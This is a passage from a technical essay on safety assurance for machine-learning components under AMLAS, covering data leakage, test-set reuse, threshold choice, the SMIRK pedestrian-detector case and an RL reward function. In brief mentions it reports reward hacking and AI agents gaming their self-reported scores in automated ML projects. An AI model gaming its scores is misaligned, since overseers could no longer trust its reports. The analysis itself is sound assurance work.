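The driving result is the most relevant to a road-sign detector. Poh and colleagues trained one copy of each model on the usual data and another on data from separate places, then tested both on scenes neither had trained on. DiffusionDrive's average score was six points lower when it was trained on separate places, and it failed completely in 10.6% of scenes rather than 5.4%. The difference between the copies was 6.9 points where one of the usual training drives had passed the same spot, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the usual data also predicted roads outside the camera's view. A model without sensors, which could not recognise a place,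 lost only 1.5 points, so other differences between the two training sets explain little of the drop.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one car manufacturer for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. All six who built models or prepared data had come across data leakage, at work or in academic or personal projects. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. The engineers relied more on experience than on formal policy to prevent leakage. Ten interviews at one company can't establish how common leakage is in the industry, but they show that the simplest form of it happens there.

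Software can catch some of these mistakes. *LeakageDetector* (2025) presents a plugin that finds and corrects leakage in machine-learning code, and *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) extends it to notebooks, the interactive documents many developers work in. Such a tool can detect that a program processes the data before splitting them, but it can't determine from the code that two image files show the same stop sign.

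### Why a test score needs a record

Leakage gives process evidence a clearer role than it has for hyperparameters, because a record of how the team split its images affects what the test result means. The argument runs as follows:

1. An internal test score indicates how the detector will do on new roads only if the test images are as unfamiliar to it as those roads will be.
2. Leakage can give a poor detector the same score that a good detector would earn without it.
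3. The score alone therefore can't show whether the detector is good.
4. A record of how the team collected, divided and processed the data can show whether leakage occurred.
5. Developers therefore need process evidence to justify relying on the score.

A detector that passes on leaked images has still met the requirement on the internal test data, so claim G4.2 is literally true. But the leakage undermines J4.1, the developers' reason for thinking that this result indicates anything about safety.

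How unfamiliar the test images need to be depends on where the car will drive. A shuttle on a fixed route passes the same signs every day, so a test on photographs of those signs from other days may be fair. The same test would be misleading for a car sold across the country. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly allow training and test samples to be related when the claim is about data related in the same way. The log therefore has to record how the split relates to the operating environment.

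Engineers can sometimes detect leakage from the score. Some engineers Babu and colleagues interviewed became suspicious when a result seemed too good to be true. That may work when a detector finds 98% of signs in dense fog, but a rise in score from 0.85 to 0.92 caused by leakage would look like ordinary progress.

A team can also find leakage without a written record, by searching the images themselves. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) did this for a collection of pictures of computer hardware. It gave each image a 64-bit fingerprint, grouped images whose fingerprints differed in at most six bits, and found that a random split would have left 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in training. The fourth premise does not require a written record to be the only way to find leakage.

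But related images don't always look alike. One of the car engineers described driving data from the same location, facing different directions. Comparing pixels would miss this overlap, but recorded positions would reveal it if they had been kept. Without such records, it may be impossible to tell whether a split is clean. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time-series data, checked whether the same person, device or recording session had contributed to both sides of each split, and marked the split "unknown" where neither the documentation nor the data settled this.

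A statement that "we prevented leakage" is weak evidence, because a team that overlooked a leak would write the same thing. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers must justify in detail their claim that there is no leakage. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code, data and computing environment, and that wrong answers may give false assurance. According to Princeton University, reading the four civil war papers would not have exposed any of their errors. A useful log therefore includes the file lists and the code that made the split, so that a reviewer can repeat the split.

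It should also report measured overlap, even when the result is unwelcome, so that a reviewer can take it into account. *BhopalMLS* (2026), which presents laser scans of an Indian city, reports that 35% of its test route lies within five metres of a training route, compared with 6.7% of its validation route.

### When independent verification is not enough

Independent verification in AMLAS already provides a safeguard against leakage in the development data. If leakage inflated the internal score, the verification score should be lower. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) gives an example from object detection. With a random split, a detector scored 80.0 on validation images and 61.5 on a separate test set. When the researchers kept related images together to prevent leakage, the validation score fell to 70.0, while the test score hardly changed, at 62.5.

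This objection is largely right for leakage confined to the developers' own data, because the verification result protects the safety case even if the log is poor. The log still helps to explain a drop in performance between the internal test and verification, because verification engineers deliberately choose difficult images. If the road-sign detector falls from 98% in the internal test to 85% in verification, the cause could be leakage in the first or harder images in the second, and the remedies differ. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) describes this problem in software that recognises malicious programs. Accuracy fell from 45% to 21% when researchers trained the software on older programs and tested it on newer ones. Splitting the data by age removed most near-duplicates but also made the task harder, so they could not attribute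 the whole drop to leakage.

Verification can't catch leakage that affects the development, internal test and verification data alike. In AMLAS, one activity in Stage 3 produces all three data sets. If their images come from the same drives, the verification team can keep all its files hidden from the developers and still test the detector on signs that appear in the training data. Paterson and colleagues also allow verification engineers to alter existing samples when they can't photograph a rare condition. If they add fog to a development image, they test the detector on an augmented copy of a training example. In either case, the internal test and verification scores would agree, and a reviewer could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

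Verification can miss hidden labels in the same way. If most hazards in the verification data are also simulated, a model that recognises simulator artefacts will do well on that data. The engineers can check for this by scoring the real images separately, but they need to know which images are simulated.

Pretrained models may introduce leakage from before the project began. Suppose the developers of the truck network trained it on a public collection of road signs, and the road-sign team later divides the same collection into development, internal test and verification data. Even if the team splits the data perfectly and keeps the verification images secret, the weights it started from already reflect all three sets. Roth cites a 2025 study by Apicella and colleagues that found a greater risk of leakage when developers reuse models through tools whose workings they can't see.

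The road-sign team can't rule this out from its log unless the log includes the truck network's list of training data. If no list exists, the team can photograph new signs after the truck network's weights were released, on roads that the truck's developers are unlikely to have used. Rephotographing old signs would not be enough, because the truck's cameras may have recorded them years earlier.

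## Internal testing and the choice among candidate models

A clean data split makes the internal test fair, but developers still have to show that passing it is good evidence. Claim G4.2, that the selected model passes this test, is the only claim in the learning argument that rests on product evidence. Every finished safety case will include a pass on this test, because developers whose candidate fails train another. A reviewer therefore needs to know how easily a poor detector could also have passed.

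Developers address this in justification J4.1. They have to justify the measure, the number of test images, and how closely those images resemble the ones the car will encounter. They should also allow for the number of candidates they tried, although Stage 4 does not require this.

### Does the measure fit the requirement?

The road-sign example from Paterson and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose a measure that suits the safety requirements. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 92% of frames and never reports a sign that isn't there. Its precision is perfect at every level of recall up to 0.92 and counts as zero beyond that, so its average precision is 0.92, which meets the ML safety requirement of 0.90. But it misses the sign in 8% of frames, and the safety requirement from which the team derived the 0.90 allows only 5%. G4.2 would therefore be true of a detector that violates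 the original safety requirement.

Average precision can't exceed the highest recall a detector reaches, so raising the minimum to 0.95 would exclude this case. Some risk would remain, because average precision covers every confidence threshold and the car uses only one. A detector might reach 95% recall only at a threshold so low that it also reports many nonexistent signs. Developers can deal with this by reporting the shares of missed frames and false detections at the threshold they intend to install.

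### How many test signs are enough?

If a detector misses a share p of signs, the chance that it finds all of n independent signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that wants to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs to test about 30,000 signs with no misses. It needs about 47,000 signs if the detector misses one, and about 63,000 if it misses two.

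Images of the same sign are not independent, so a set of 50,000 images with 30 of each sign amounts to only about 1,700 independent tests. Even if the model missed none of the signs, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 0.18%.

The robustness requirement is harder still to test, because it applies in each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions. A test set of 5,000 images has fewer than three per combination on average. To show a miss rate below 5% in every combination, a team would need at least 59 signs for each, or about 102,000 in total, and the model would have to detect them all. In practice the team will pool results, for instance by reporting one figure for all images with heavy rain. J4.1 should then state the assumption that heavy rain combined with a half-hidden sign is no worse than expected from the separate results.

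The guidance's eye-disease example comes from *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018). De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues planned their sample size, calculating that they needed 553 patients to estimate sensitivity (the share of real cases the model finds) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves out) to within five percentage points. They tested the model on 997 patients, of whom 252 needed urgent referral. The model did not send any of the 252 home for observation only, the most serious mistake it could make. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of that mistake among urgent patients could still be as high as 1.2%.

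### Do the test images resemble those in use?

All these calculations assume that test images and operating images come from the same population. De Fauw and colleagues found that their model made the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients scanned on the type of machine used in training, but for 46.6% of those scanned on another manufacturer's machine. Testing more patients on the original machine would not have revealed this difference. After the researchers retrained part of the system with 152 scans from the new machine, it was wrong for 4 of 116 patients (3.4%), though with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

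The mix of conditions in the test set matters as well as their range. Paterson and colleagues want images for every viable combination of conditions, so the densest of their four fog levels might make up a quarter of the test set. Suppose the detector finds 80% of signs in the densest fog and 98% otherwise. It would find 93.5% of signs in the test set and fail the 95% requirement, but it would find 97.8% on roads where dense fog accounts for 1% of driving. If the requirement had to hold only on average, the car could be allowed to drive in dense fog with a detector that misses one sign in five. The team therefore has to decide whether the 95% applies to an average journey or to a journey in fog.

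### Testing many candidates

Developers often train hundreds of candidate models and test them on the same images. Some models will score higher on those images than they would on new ones, and developers are more likely to choose these models.

For one model fixed before the test, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading score. The chance that the measured rate on n independent images differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). With k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that total to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

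ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

With 5,000 test images, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for one model, 2.4 for 10, 3.0 for 200 and 3.6 for 10,000. It grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k is inside a logarithm. To be confident that the best of 200 detectors finds at least 95% of signs, the team needs it to find 98% of those in the test images. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for every possible true rate. For true rates near 95%, a normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 points for one model and 1.1 for 200.

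These margins can decide whether an unsafe detector passes. Suppose all 200 candidates truly find 94% of signs, so none meets the 95% requirement. If the test contains 5,000 independent signs and the candidates' errors are unrelated, there is about a one in four chance that at least one candidate passes by luck. With 1,000 signs, about 18 candidates would pass. Real candidates trained the same way tend to miss the same signs, which reduces the number of lucky passes. Unless the developers recorded how many candidates they tested, the safety case would look the same whether the selected model was the only candidate or the luckiest of 200.

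### When earlier scores shape later candidates

The formula requires the team to fix all k candidates before the test. Developers rarely do this. They test a detector, study the result and use it to design the next one, so different scores would have led to different designs. The formula therefore has to cover every model they might have tested, which is far more than they did test.

Hawkins and colleagues encourage developers to use what they learn from internal testing when they create the next candidate model. They forbid using internal test data to create a candidate, but in their sunlight example the next candidate depends on what the developers saw in the test images.

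Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an extreme case. Someone who knows nothing about the 4,000 images in a yes-or-no test submits 1,000 lists of random answers, discards every list that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each image. The remaining lists are right about 50.6% of the time on those images, and the vote combines their small advantages into a score of about 61%, although the combined list would score 50% on new images. For 1,001 models fixed in advance, the margin would be only 3.6 points. Blum and Hardt prove that this kind of inflation grows with √(k/n), much faster than the logarithm in the formula.

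A team that combines the candidates with the best test scores into one model is doing something similar to submitting random answers, which no road-sign developer would do. So is a search program that repeatedly adjusts the best-scoring settings.

#### Limiting what the test reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the damage depends on how much information developers get from the test. If all they learn from it fits into b bits, they could proceed in at most 2ᵇ different ways, and the formula can cover them all. The table applies this reasoning to up to 200 candidates and 5,000 test images.

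| What the team learns from each test | Models it might have tested | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 200 are finished | 200 | 3.0 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 200 | 3.0 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the fifth pass | 2.6 billion | 5.0 |
| Pass or fail for all 200 | about 10⁶⁰ | 11.9 |
| The exact score of all 200 | about 10⁷³⁶ | 41 |

A team that stops at the first model to pass needs no larger margin than one that tests a fixed list of models. Every earlier result was a "fail", so the team could have followed only one sequence of designs. It can therefore redesign the detector after each failure and still rely on the 3.0-point margin, provided it learns nothing else about the test images. The team would have to use the validation images to look for problems such as bright sunlight, and it would have to accept the first model that passes rather than choose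 among several.

The margins in the lower rows are worst cases, and developers who act sensibly on a score will do much less harm. Some methods can also safely release more than a pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method lets developers check whether a model does about as well on the test data as on the training data. They get only a confirmation if it does, and a figure with random noise added if it doesn't. The noise stops them from fitting the next model to small details of the test set. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the developers don't overfit too often.

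The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine learning competitions, publishes a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. The number of such improvements is limited, so entrants learn little from the scores however many models they submit. A version of the random-answer attack inflated the leading score only slightly. The proven guarantee is much looser. For 200 submissions and 5,000 images, it ensures only that the best score is accurate to within about 20 percentage points, which is too loose to check a 95% requirement.

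*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) extends the pass-or-fail approach to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that help. Its method, REUSE, reveals only whether a change was accepted and divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions. A team developing a detector could adopt the same rule.

A simpler remedy is to hold back half the internal test images until the choice of model is final. With 2,500 images and one model, the margin is 2.7 points, slightly smaller than the 3.0 points for 200 fixed candidates on all 5,000 images. This margin is valid however the developers used the other half.

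### How much harm reuse does in practice

Researchers have looked for this kind of overfitting in public benchmarks, where thousands of people have tuned models to the same test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most popular image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

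The drop in accuracy on the new tests did not fit the pattern expected from reusing the old ones. If researchers had been tuning models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had seen the most earlier scores. On CIFAR-10, however, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the old test to 95.5% on the new one, while an older method's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of models hardly changed on either dataset. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

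Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the scores almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores. A small difference in how people select images can therefore lower a model's score by 11 points, several times the margin for 200 fixed candidate models, so for J4.1 the source of the test images is a more urgent question than the number of candidate models.

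Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found the same in a wider range of tasks. They examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one test set throughout and a second, unused set decides the final ranking. They compared scores on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Later work offers several explanations, each of which fits a public competition better than a safety project. Blum and Hardt had already suggested that people who check only whether they have beaten the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so testing a hundred of them is less risky than testing a hundred unrelated ones. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), tests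 with many possible labels are harder to overfit because a score reveals less about each answer. ImageNet has a thousand labels, whereas the stop-sign test has only two possible results, since the detector either finds the sign or misses it.

The size of the test set also matters. The ImageNet test set that researchers reuse has 50,000 images, but a road-sign team might have only 50 that show a half-hidden sign in dense fog. If the team redesigns the detector until it passes on those 50, the Kaggle results give little reassurance that it has not overfitted to them.

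*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) gives a further, theoretical reason for caution when a benchmark reports several criteria for each model instead of one overall score. With a small, fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But if the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the required size can rise to the order of √k, the same as for unrestricted scores. For 200 submissions, the base-2 logarithm is less than 8, whereas AMLAS calls for results across 1,728 combinations of conditions. The theorem covers the worst case, but simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks also inflated scores.

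Automation could make the problem more common by multiplying the number of candidates. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents carrying out machine learning projects chose their final entries by validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised their rate of winning medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from overfitting to the validation data and from gaming of the agents' self-reported scores. Some of it would remain without either, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck in the test. A team that lets agents search overnight should record how many candidates they tried and which data they used to rank them.

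Developers still lack some of the evidence they most need. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes such tuning as common but notes that no earlier study had isolated its effect on a widely used benchmark. Overfitting from reusing a test set is probably small when the set is large and the team reports one overall score. It could be much larger when a team reports results for many rare conditions, and the easiest protection is to keep some images unused.

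### Setting the threshold

A trained classifier gives a probability, and developers choose the threshold at which the system acts. Plotting the share of real cases found against the share of other cases that raise a false alarm, for each threshold, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect model's curve would reach the top left corner, where the model finds every real case and raises no false alarms.

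Take the 252 urgent and 745 other patients from the retinal study, with invented results for three thresholds:

| Threshold for urgent referral | Urgent patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 227 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 242 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 249 | 149 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 finds 15 more urgent patients and adds 22 false alarms, fewer than two for each extra patient found. Lowering it further to 0.05 finds another seven and adds 112 false alarms, or 16 for each extra patient. A clinic should take that second step only if missing an urgent patient is worse than giving 16 people an unnecessary urgent appointment. Where only 1% of patients are urgent, the same step would add more than 500 false alarms for each extra patient found, so a threshold that suits an eye hospital may be wrong for a high-street optician.

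Rules that automatically choose a threshold contain the same judgement implicitly. For diagnosing individual conditions, De Fauw and colleagues maximised the average of sensitivity and specificity. They transformed the model's output q into p = aq / (aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)) and acted when p reached 0.5, which is equivalent to q reaching 1 − a. With a = 0.8, the threshold is q = 0.2. If 5% of patients have a condition, maximising this average treats one missed case as equal to 19 false alarms, although the rule looks neutral.

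For referral decisions, they asked clinicians to give penalty points to each kind of mistake. They then averaged two tables of penalties, one using these points and one counting every mistake equally. Hawkins and colleagues describe the resulting point on the ROC curve as the acceptable trade-off. This is true only if it is acceptable to give the two tables equal weight, and a safety case would need to include a reason for that weighting.

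De Fauw and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation data and kept the test patients for the final measurement. By contrast, *Automated diabetic retinopathy grading and screening using deep learning* reports thresholds that maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the test set. This doesn't affect the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. But the F1 scores are the best that any threshold could have achieved on those patients, and a clinic that fixed its threshold in advance should expect somewhat lower scores. The bias from choosing a single threshold this way is usually small unless the test set contains few positive cases.

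### Which error does more harm?

Comparing the model with human experts does not remove the need for this judgement. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model can be considered better than the first specialist at avoiding one kind of mistake, labelling urgent cases as routine, because it made 13 such mistakes and the specialist made 20. Whether the counts support that depends on how many of the mistakes were on the same patients. If none were, a gap at least this large would arise about 30% of the time between equally good judges. If all 13 of the model's mistakes were among the specialist's 20, it would arise less than 2% of the time. The totals don't distinguish these cases, so developers should report the overlap.

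The result of the comparison also depended on what information the experts had. When the eight experts saw only the scan, the model made significantly fewer wrong referrals than six of them. When they also had a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes, as they would in a clinic, the model did significantly better than only three. Even clearly outperforming all the experts would not establish that the model's error rate is acceptable.

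For the road-sign detector, the team chooses among Pareto-optimal models. In the earlier example, model A misses the sign in 4% of frames and falsely reports one in 0.3%, while B misses 2% and falsely reports 0.8%. If a stop sign is in range in 100 of every 10,000 frames, B misses two fewer frames than A and reports about 50 more nonexistent signs. B is the better choice only if missing a sign in a frame does at least 25 times as much harm as falsely reporting one. In a district where a sign is in range in one frame out of ten, this ratio falls to a little over two.

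Developers can calculate this ratio from test results, but the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have to judge whether the actual ratio of harms exceeds it. A useful log entry would state both, such as "B is preferable if a missed frame does at least 25 times the harm of a false one. The vehicle safety team estimates that it does more than 100 times the harm on the roads in scope." A reviewer could then challenge the estimate or notice that the car is now used on different roads.

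The measured positions of A and B are uncertain. If the 4% and 2% come from 200 signs, the gap could easily be due to chance, and among 200 candidates, those that look Pareto-optimal will include some that scored well by luck. Choosing a model on one half of the internal test data and measuring its performance on the other half would deal with both problems.

### What internal testing adds to verification

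The simplest margin applies to verification in Stage 5, because the verification engineers test one model and nobody used the verification images to choose it. If internal testing and verification cover the same conditions with similar numbers of images, the verification result is better evidence.

It stays better only while the verification team rarely has to repeat the test. If the developers skipped internal testing and sent all 200 candidates to verification, learning only whether each one passed until one did, the margin for 5,000 images would rise from 1.9 points to 3.0. In practice they would also learn how candidates failed, for example on half-hidden signs in fog. The engineers would then have to find new images of that kind, which is slow and expensive for rare conditions. Internal testing lets developers find most of their mistakes using data that are cheaper to replace.

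Internal testing also helps developers decide what to do next. Because the verification set is deliberately difficult, they need a steadier measure of whether a change of data or settings has helped.

Both benefits come from testing itself, and they would remain if the safety case left out G4.2. The final argument would lose a second measurement, which could matter if the verification set is small or has too few ordinary images to establish how often the detector reports nonexistent signs in everyday driving. The internal test data can provide an estimate of that rate once the team weights the results to match the mix of conditions on real roads. If verification already covers ordinary driving with enough images, G4.2 adds little support for the claim that the model is safe.

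Leaving out how the developers used each data set would weaken the case more. To interpret a verification pass properly, a reviewer needs to know how many models the team had submitted before it and what the developers learned from each failure. AMLAS requires a verification log that records how the team kept the data hidden, and the count fits naturally there. An entry such as "third model submitted; the developers learned only that the first two had failed" would let a reviewer calculate the margin, which G4.2 currently does not.

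## The development log in two published safety cases

AMLAS asks for the effect of each key decision as well as the decision and its justification, so a complete entry in the development log has three parts:

- The record is what the developers did, such as ending training after ten passes through the data.
- The reason is why they did it, such as to avoid overfitting.
- The demonstration is a measurement of whether it helped, such as a comparison with a detector trained for thirty passes.

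A reviewer has to check the record, the reason and the demonstration differently. Training code and saved files are enough to confirm the record. The reviewer can test the reason by asking whether it would support a different decision equally well, and the demonstration by repeating the comparison. Only the demonstration can establish whether a decision made the model better or worse.

Two published safety cases, one for a pedestrian detector and one for a small delivery vehicle, contain enough detail to check their development log entries in this way.

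### SMIRK, a pedestrian detector in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They believe it was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5s detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the outlier filter, rejects detections that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The operating conditions are simple: a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

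The simulator has eight pedestrian figures, and each acted out the same 616 scenarios. To avoid leakage, the team used each figure in only one of the three data sets.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casually dressed man, woman in business casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casually dressed woman, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
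| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

The companies Semcon and Infotiv led the model's development and verification, respectively. The verification data include 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they show only three different human figures. The images test distances and positions thoroughly but provide very little evidence about how SMIRK performs on people who look different from one another.

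The log is short, and part of it describes file formats. Borg and colleagues explain several important decisions in other parts of the paper.

| Decision | Where it appears | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Before the log | Record and reason: the best balance of speed and accuracy in its supplier's published experiments |
| Default activation functions, optimiser and loss | Before the log | Record |
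| Whole video sequences assigned to training or validation | Log | Record and reason: avoids almost identical images on both sides |
| No pretrained weights | Log | Record |
| 10 passes through the data, 8 images per batch | Log | Record |
| Confidence threshold of 0.448 | Log | Record, reason and demonstration on validation images |
| Images of a cylinder added to the development data | Data section and lessons learned | Record, reason and demonstration, without figures |
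| A single measure, average precision at 50% overlap, for selecting the model | Lessons learned | Record and reason: easier to interpret |
| No outlier filtering within 10 metres | Log of erroneous behaviour | Record, reason and demonstration: the team compared four distances |

Most entries in the log only record what the developers did. A reader can't tell why they chose ten passes rather than twenty, or how many other settings they tried. Better reasons and demonstrations appear outside the log, but claims G4.5 to G4.7 cite only the log, so a reviewer who followed the argument to its evidence would miss them.

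The SMIRK log, for example, does not mention the choice of measure used to decide which version of the detector to keep after training, although Borg and colleagues describe model selection as a fundamental decision. By default, YOLOv5 gives 10% of the weight to average precision at 50% overlap and 90% to the average over ten overlap levels from 50% to 95%. The SMIRK team used only the first measure.

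### The threshold

The log contains all three parts only for the confidence threshold, below which SMIRK ignores a bounding box. The safety requirement allows at most one false positive per 1,000 images. The developers chose a threshold of 0.448 because it met this limit on 27,843 validation images.

A careful reviewer would have doubted this demonstration. The target in the log is 0.1%, the same as the limit, despite the log's mention of a safety margin. That limit allows about 28 false positives in the 27,843 validation images. Only 0.23% of the development images show a cylinder, so probably about 64 of the validation images do, and the detector could have mistaken over 40% of those cylinders for pedestrians without exceeding the limit. The detector had also trained on the same cylinder. The validation images therefore gave almost no information about whether it would mistake an unfamiliar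 object for a person.

On the internal test data, the detector produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images within 80 metres. This rate of 0.42% is about four times the limit. Nearly all the false positives came from cones and spheres. The rate looks small because about 96% of the images contain a pedestrian. The detector was wrong on roughly one in ten of the 4,100 or so images without a pedestrian, which are the only ones where it could have caused needless braking.

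The outlier filter solved this problem on the internal test data by cutting the 444 false positives to 13. The filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders usually reconstruct familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so SMIRK ignores a detection when the reconstruction error is above a set level. SMIRK met the limit on false positives with the filter, but the detector that the log describes did not meet it alone.

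### The pedestrians SMIRK missed

The filter also removed most false positives in verification, cutting the number within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. On the internal test data, that number had risen only from 173 to 193.

Borg and colleagues report results for each type of pedestrian. The verification data contain only one woman, one child and one man, so the result for each type is also the result for a single figure. The table gives the number of images, across all distances, in which SMIRK missed each figure.

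| Figure | Without the filter | With the filter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

Borg and colleagues concentrate on the child, whom SMIRK missed most often. In 4,035 of the 4,329 misses, the child was more than 80 metres away, beyond the distance at which SMIRK has to work. Within 80 metres, it missed the child in 294 of 50,696 images, or 0.6%. Borg and colleagues attribute the distant misses to the small number of pixels a child occupies. The results for the two adults support this, because without the filter the detector almost never missed them, even though they, like the child, were absent from the development data. A detector trained on some images of children could still do better at long range, and the team could test this by training one.

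The road worker is a more serious problem because all the extra misses occurred within 50 metres. Each figure appeared in the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images at that distance show him. SMIRK missed him in about 2,600 of these, or 9%, while the safety requirement allows 7%. SMIRK meets this limit for the three figures combined but not for the road worker alone, and it must also meet a separate requirement to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. His work clothes probably differed too much from those in the filter's training images, which showed two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes.

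One mistake by the filter can have lasting effects, because SMIRK keeps treating an object as an outlier once the filter has rejected it. SMIRK still avoided a collision in all four of the standard braking tests that featured the road worker, but four tests are too few to establish that the misses are harmless.

The filter also makes it unclear whether SMIRK meets a requirement about consecutive frames. In at least 99% of five-frame sequences, SMIRK must miss a pedestrian at most once. With the filter, it missed a pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of sequences, more than the 1% this wording allows. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met because their results table uses a limit of 3%. One of the two limits may be a misprint, and SMIRK passes only if 3% is the correct one.

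Anyone can make these calculations because Borg and colleagues published unusually full results, including every score with and without the filter. Comparing those scores gives the best demonstration in the safety case, and the result counts partly against the design decision.

The log has no entry for the filter, although the developers also had to choose its structure, training data and threshold. If they had logged those choices, a reviewer could have seen that both the training and the validation images showed the same three people, and asked for a test with other clothes. The reviewer would still have needed the test results to learn that SMIRK would miss the road worker in 9% of nearby images.

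### AMLAS-RL and the reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers express what they want through the reward function rather than by labelling correct actions, which is why *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* treats the function as an essential entry in the log. A mistake in it can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way nobody wanted.

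The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one at every timestep. To meet the safety requirements, it must reach the goal before the energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

The developers train the vehicle with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that uses two neural networks. The actor network chooses the wheel speeds, and the critic network estimates how much reward those speeds will eventually bring. The developers say they chose DDPG because it suits continuous states and actions. Wheel speed can take any value within a range, so this is a good reason to reject algorithms that can only choose from a short list of actions, but it doesn't justify choosing DDPG over other algorithms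 that handle continuous actions. The developers report no comparison with any of those.

The reward at timestep t is

Rₜ = β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) − cₜ

where Dₜ is the distance to the goal and cₜ is a cost. The vehicle earns a reward for moving closer, and is meant to lose some for entering an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle. The paper gives cₜ as −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision.

These costs have the wrong sign. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the formula as printed rewards the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The actual program probably has the correct sign, since the trained vehicle seldom collided. But a reviewer would use this entry to check whether the developers had asked for the right behaviour, and would need to see the code to be sure.

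The entry also lacks a value for β, so readers cannot tell how much the penalties count relative to progress. Over a mission, the rewards for progress add up to β times the total reduction in distance, whatever route the vehicle takes. Suppose the vehicle starts two metres from the goal and reaches it. If β is 1, it earns 2 points for progress, and 20 timesteps in unsafe zones would cancel them. If β is 10, it earns 20 points, which would take 200 timesteps to cancel, so it has much less reason to avoid the zones.

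A collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in unsafe zones. The developers may have a good reason for this ratio, but the paper does not give one. They would need to justify it the way a road-sign team justifies its trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

### An average in place of a limit

Even with the right signs, the reward function does not express the requirement for unsafe zones. The requirement sets a limit for each mission, while the penalty is the same for every timestep. Ten missions that each spend 16 timesteps in unsafe zones receive a total penalty of 16 points. The total is the same if eight missions spend no time there and two spend 80 timesteps each, but those two far exceed the limit.

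In any case, the vehicle could not reliably stay within the limit. Its only inputs are 48 sensor readings, which cover the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle in 16 directions each. They do not include how long the vehicle has spent in unsafe zones or how much energy remains, and the actor network has no memory. A vehicle that has used 19 of its 20 timesteps therefore behaves exactly as it would if it had used none. A reviewer could find this flaw before training by comparing the inputs with the requirements.

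The tests again mistakenly use an average. The table shows the results of the internal test and the verification team's three checks.

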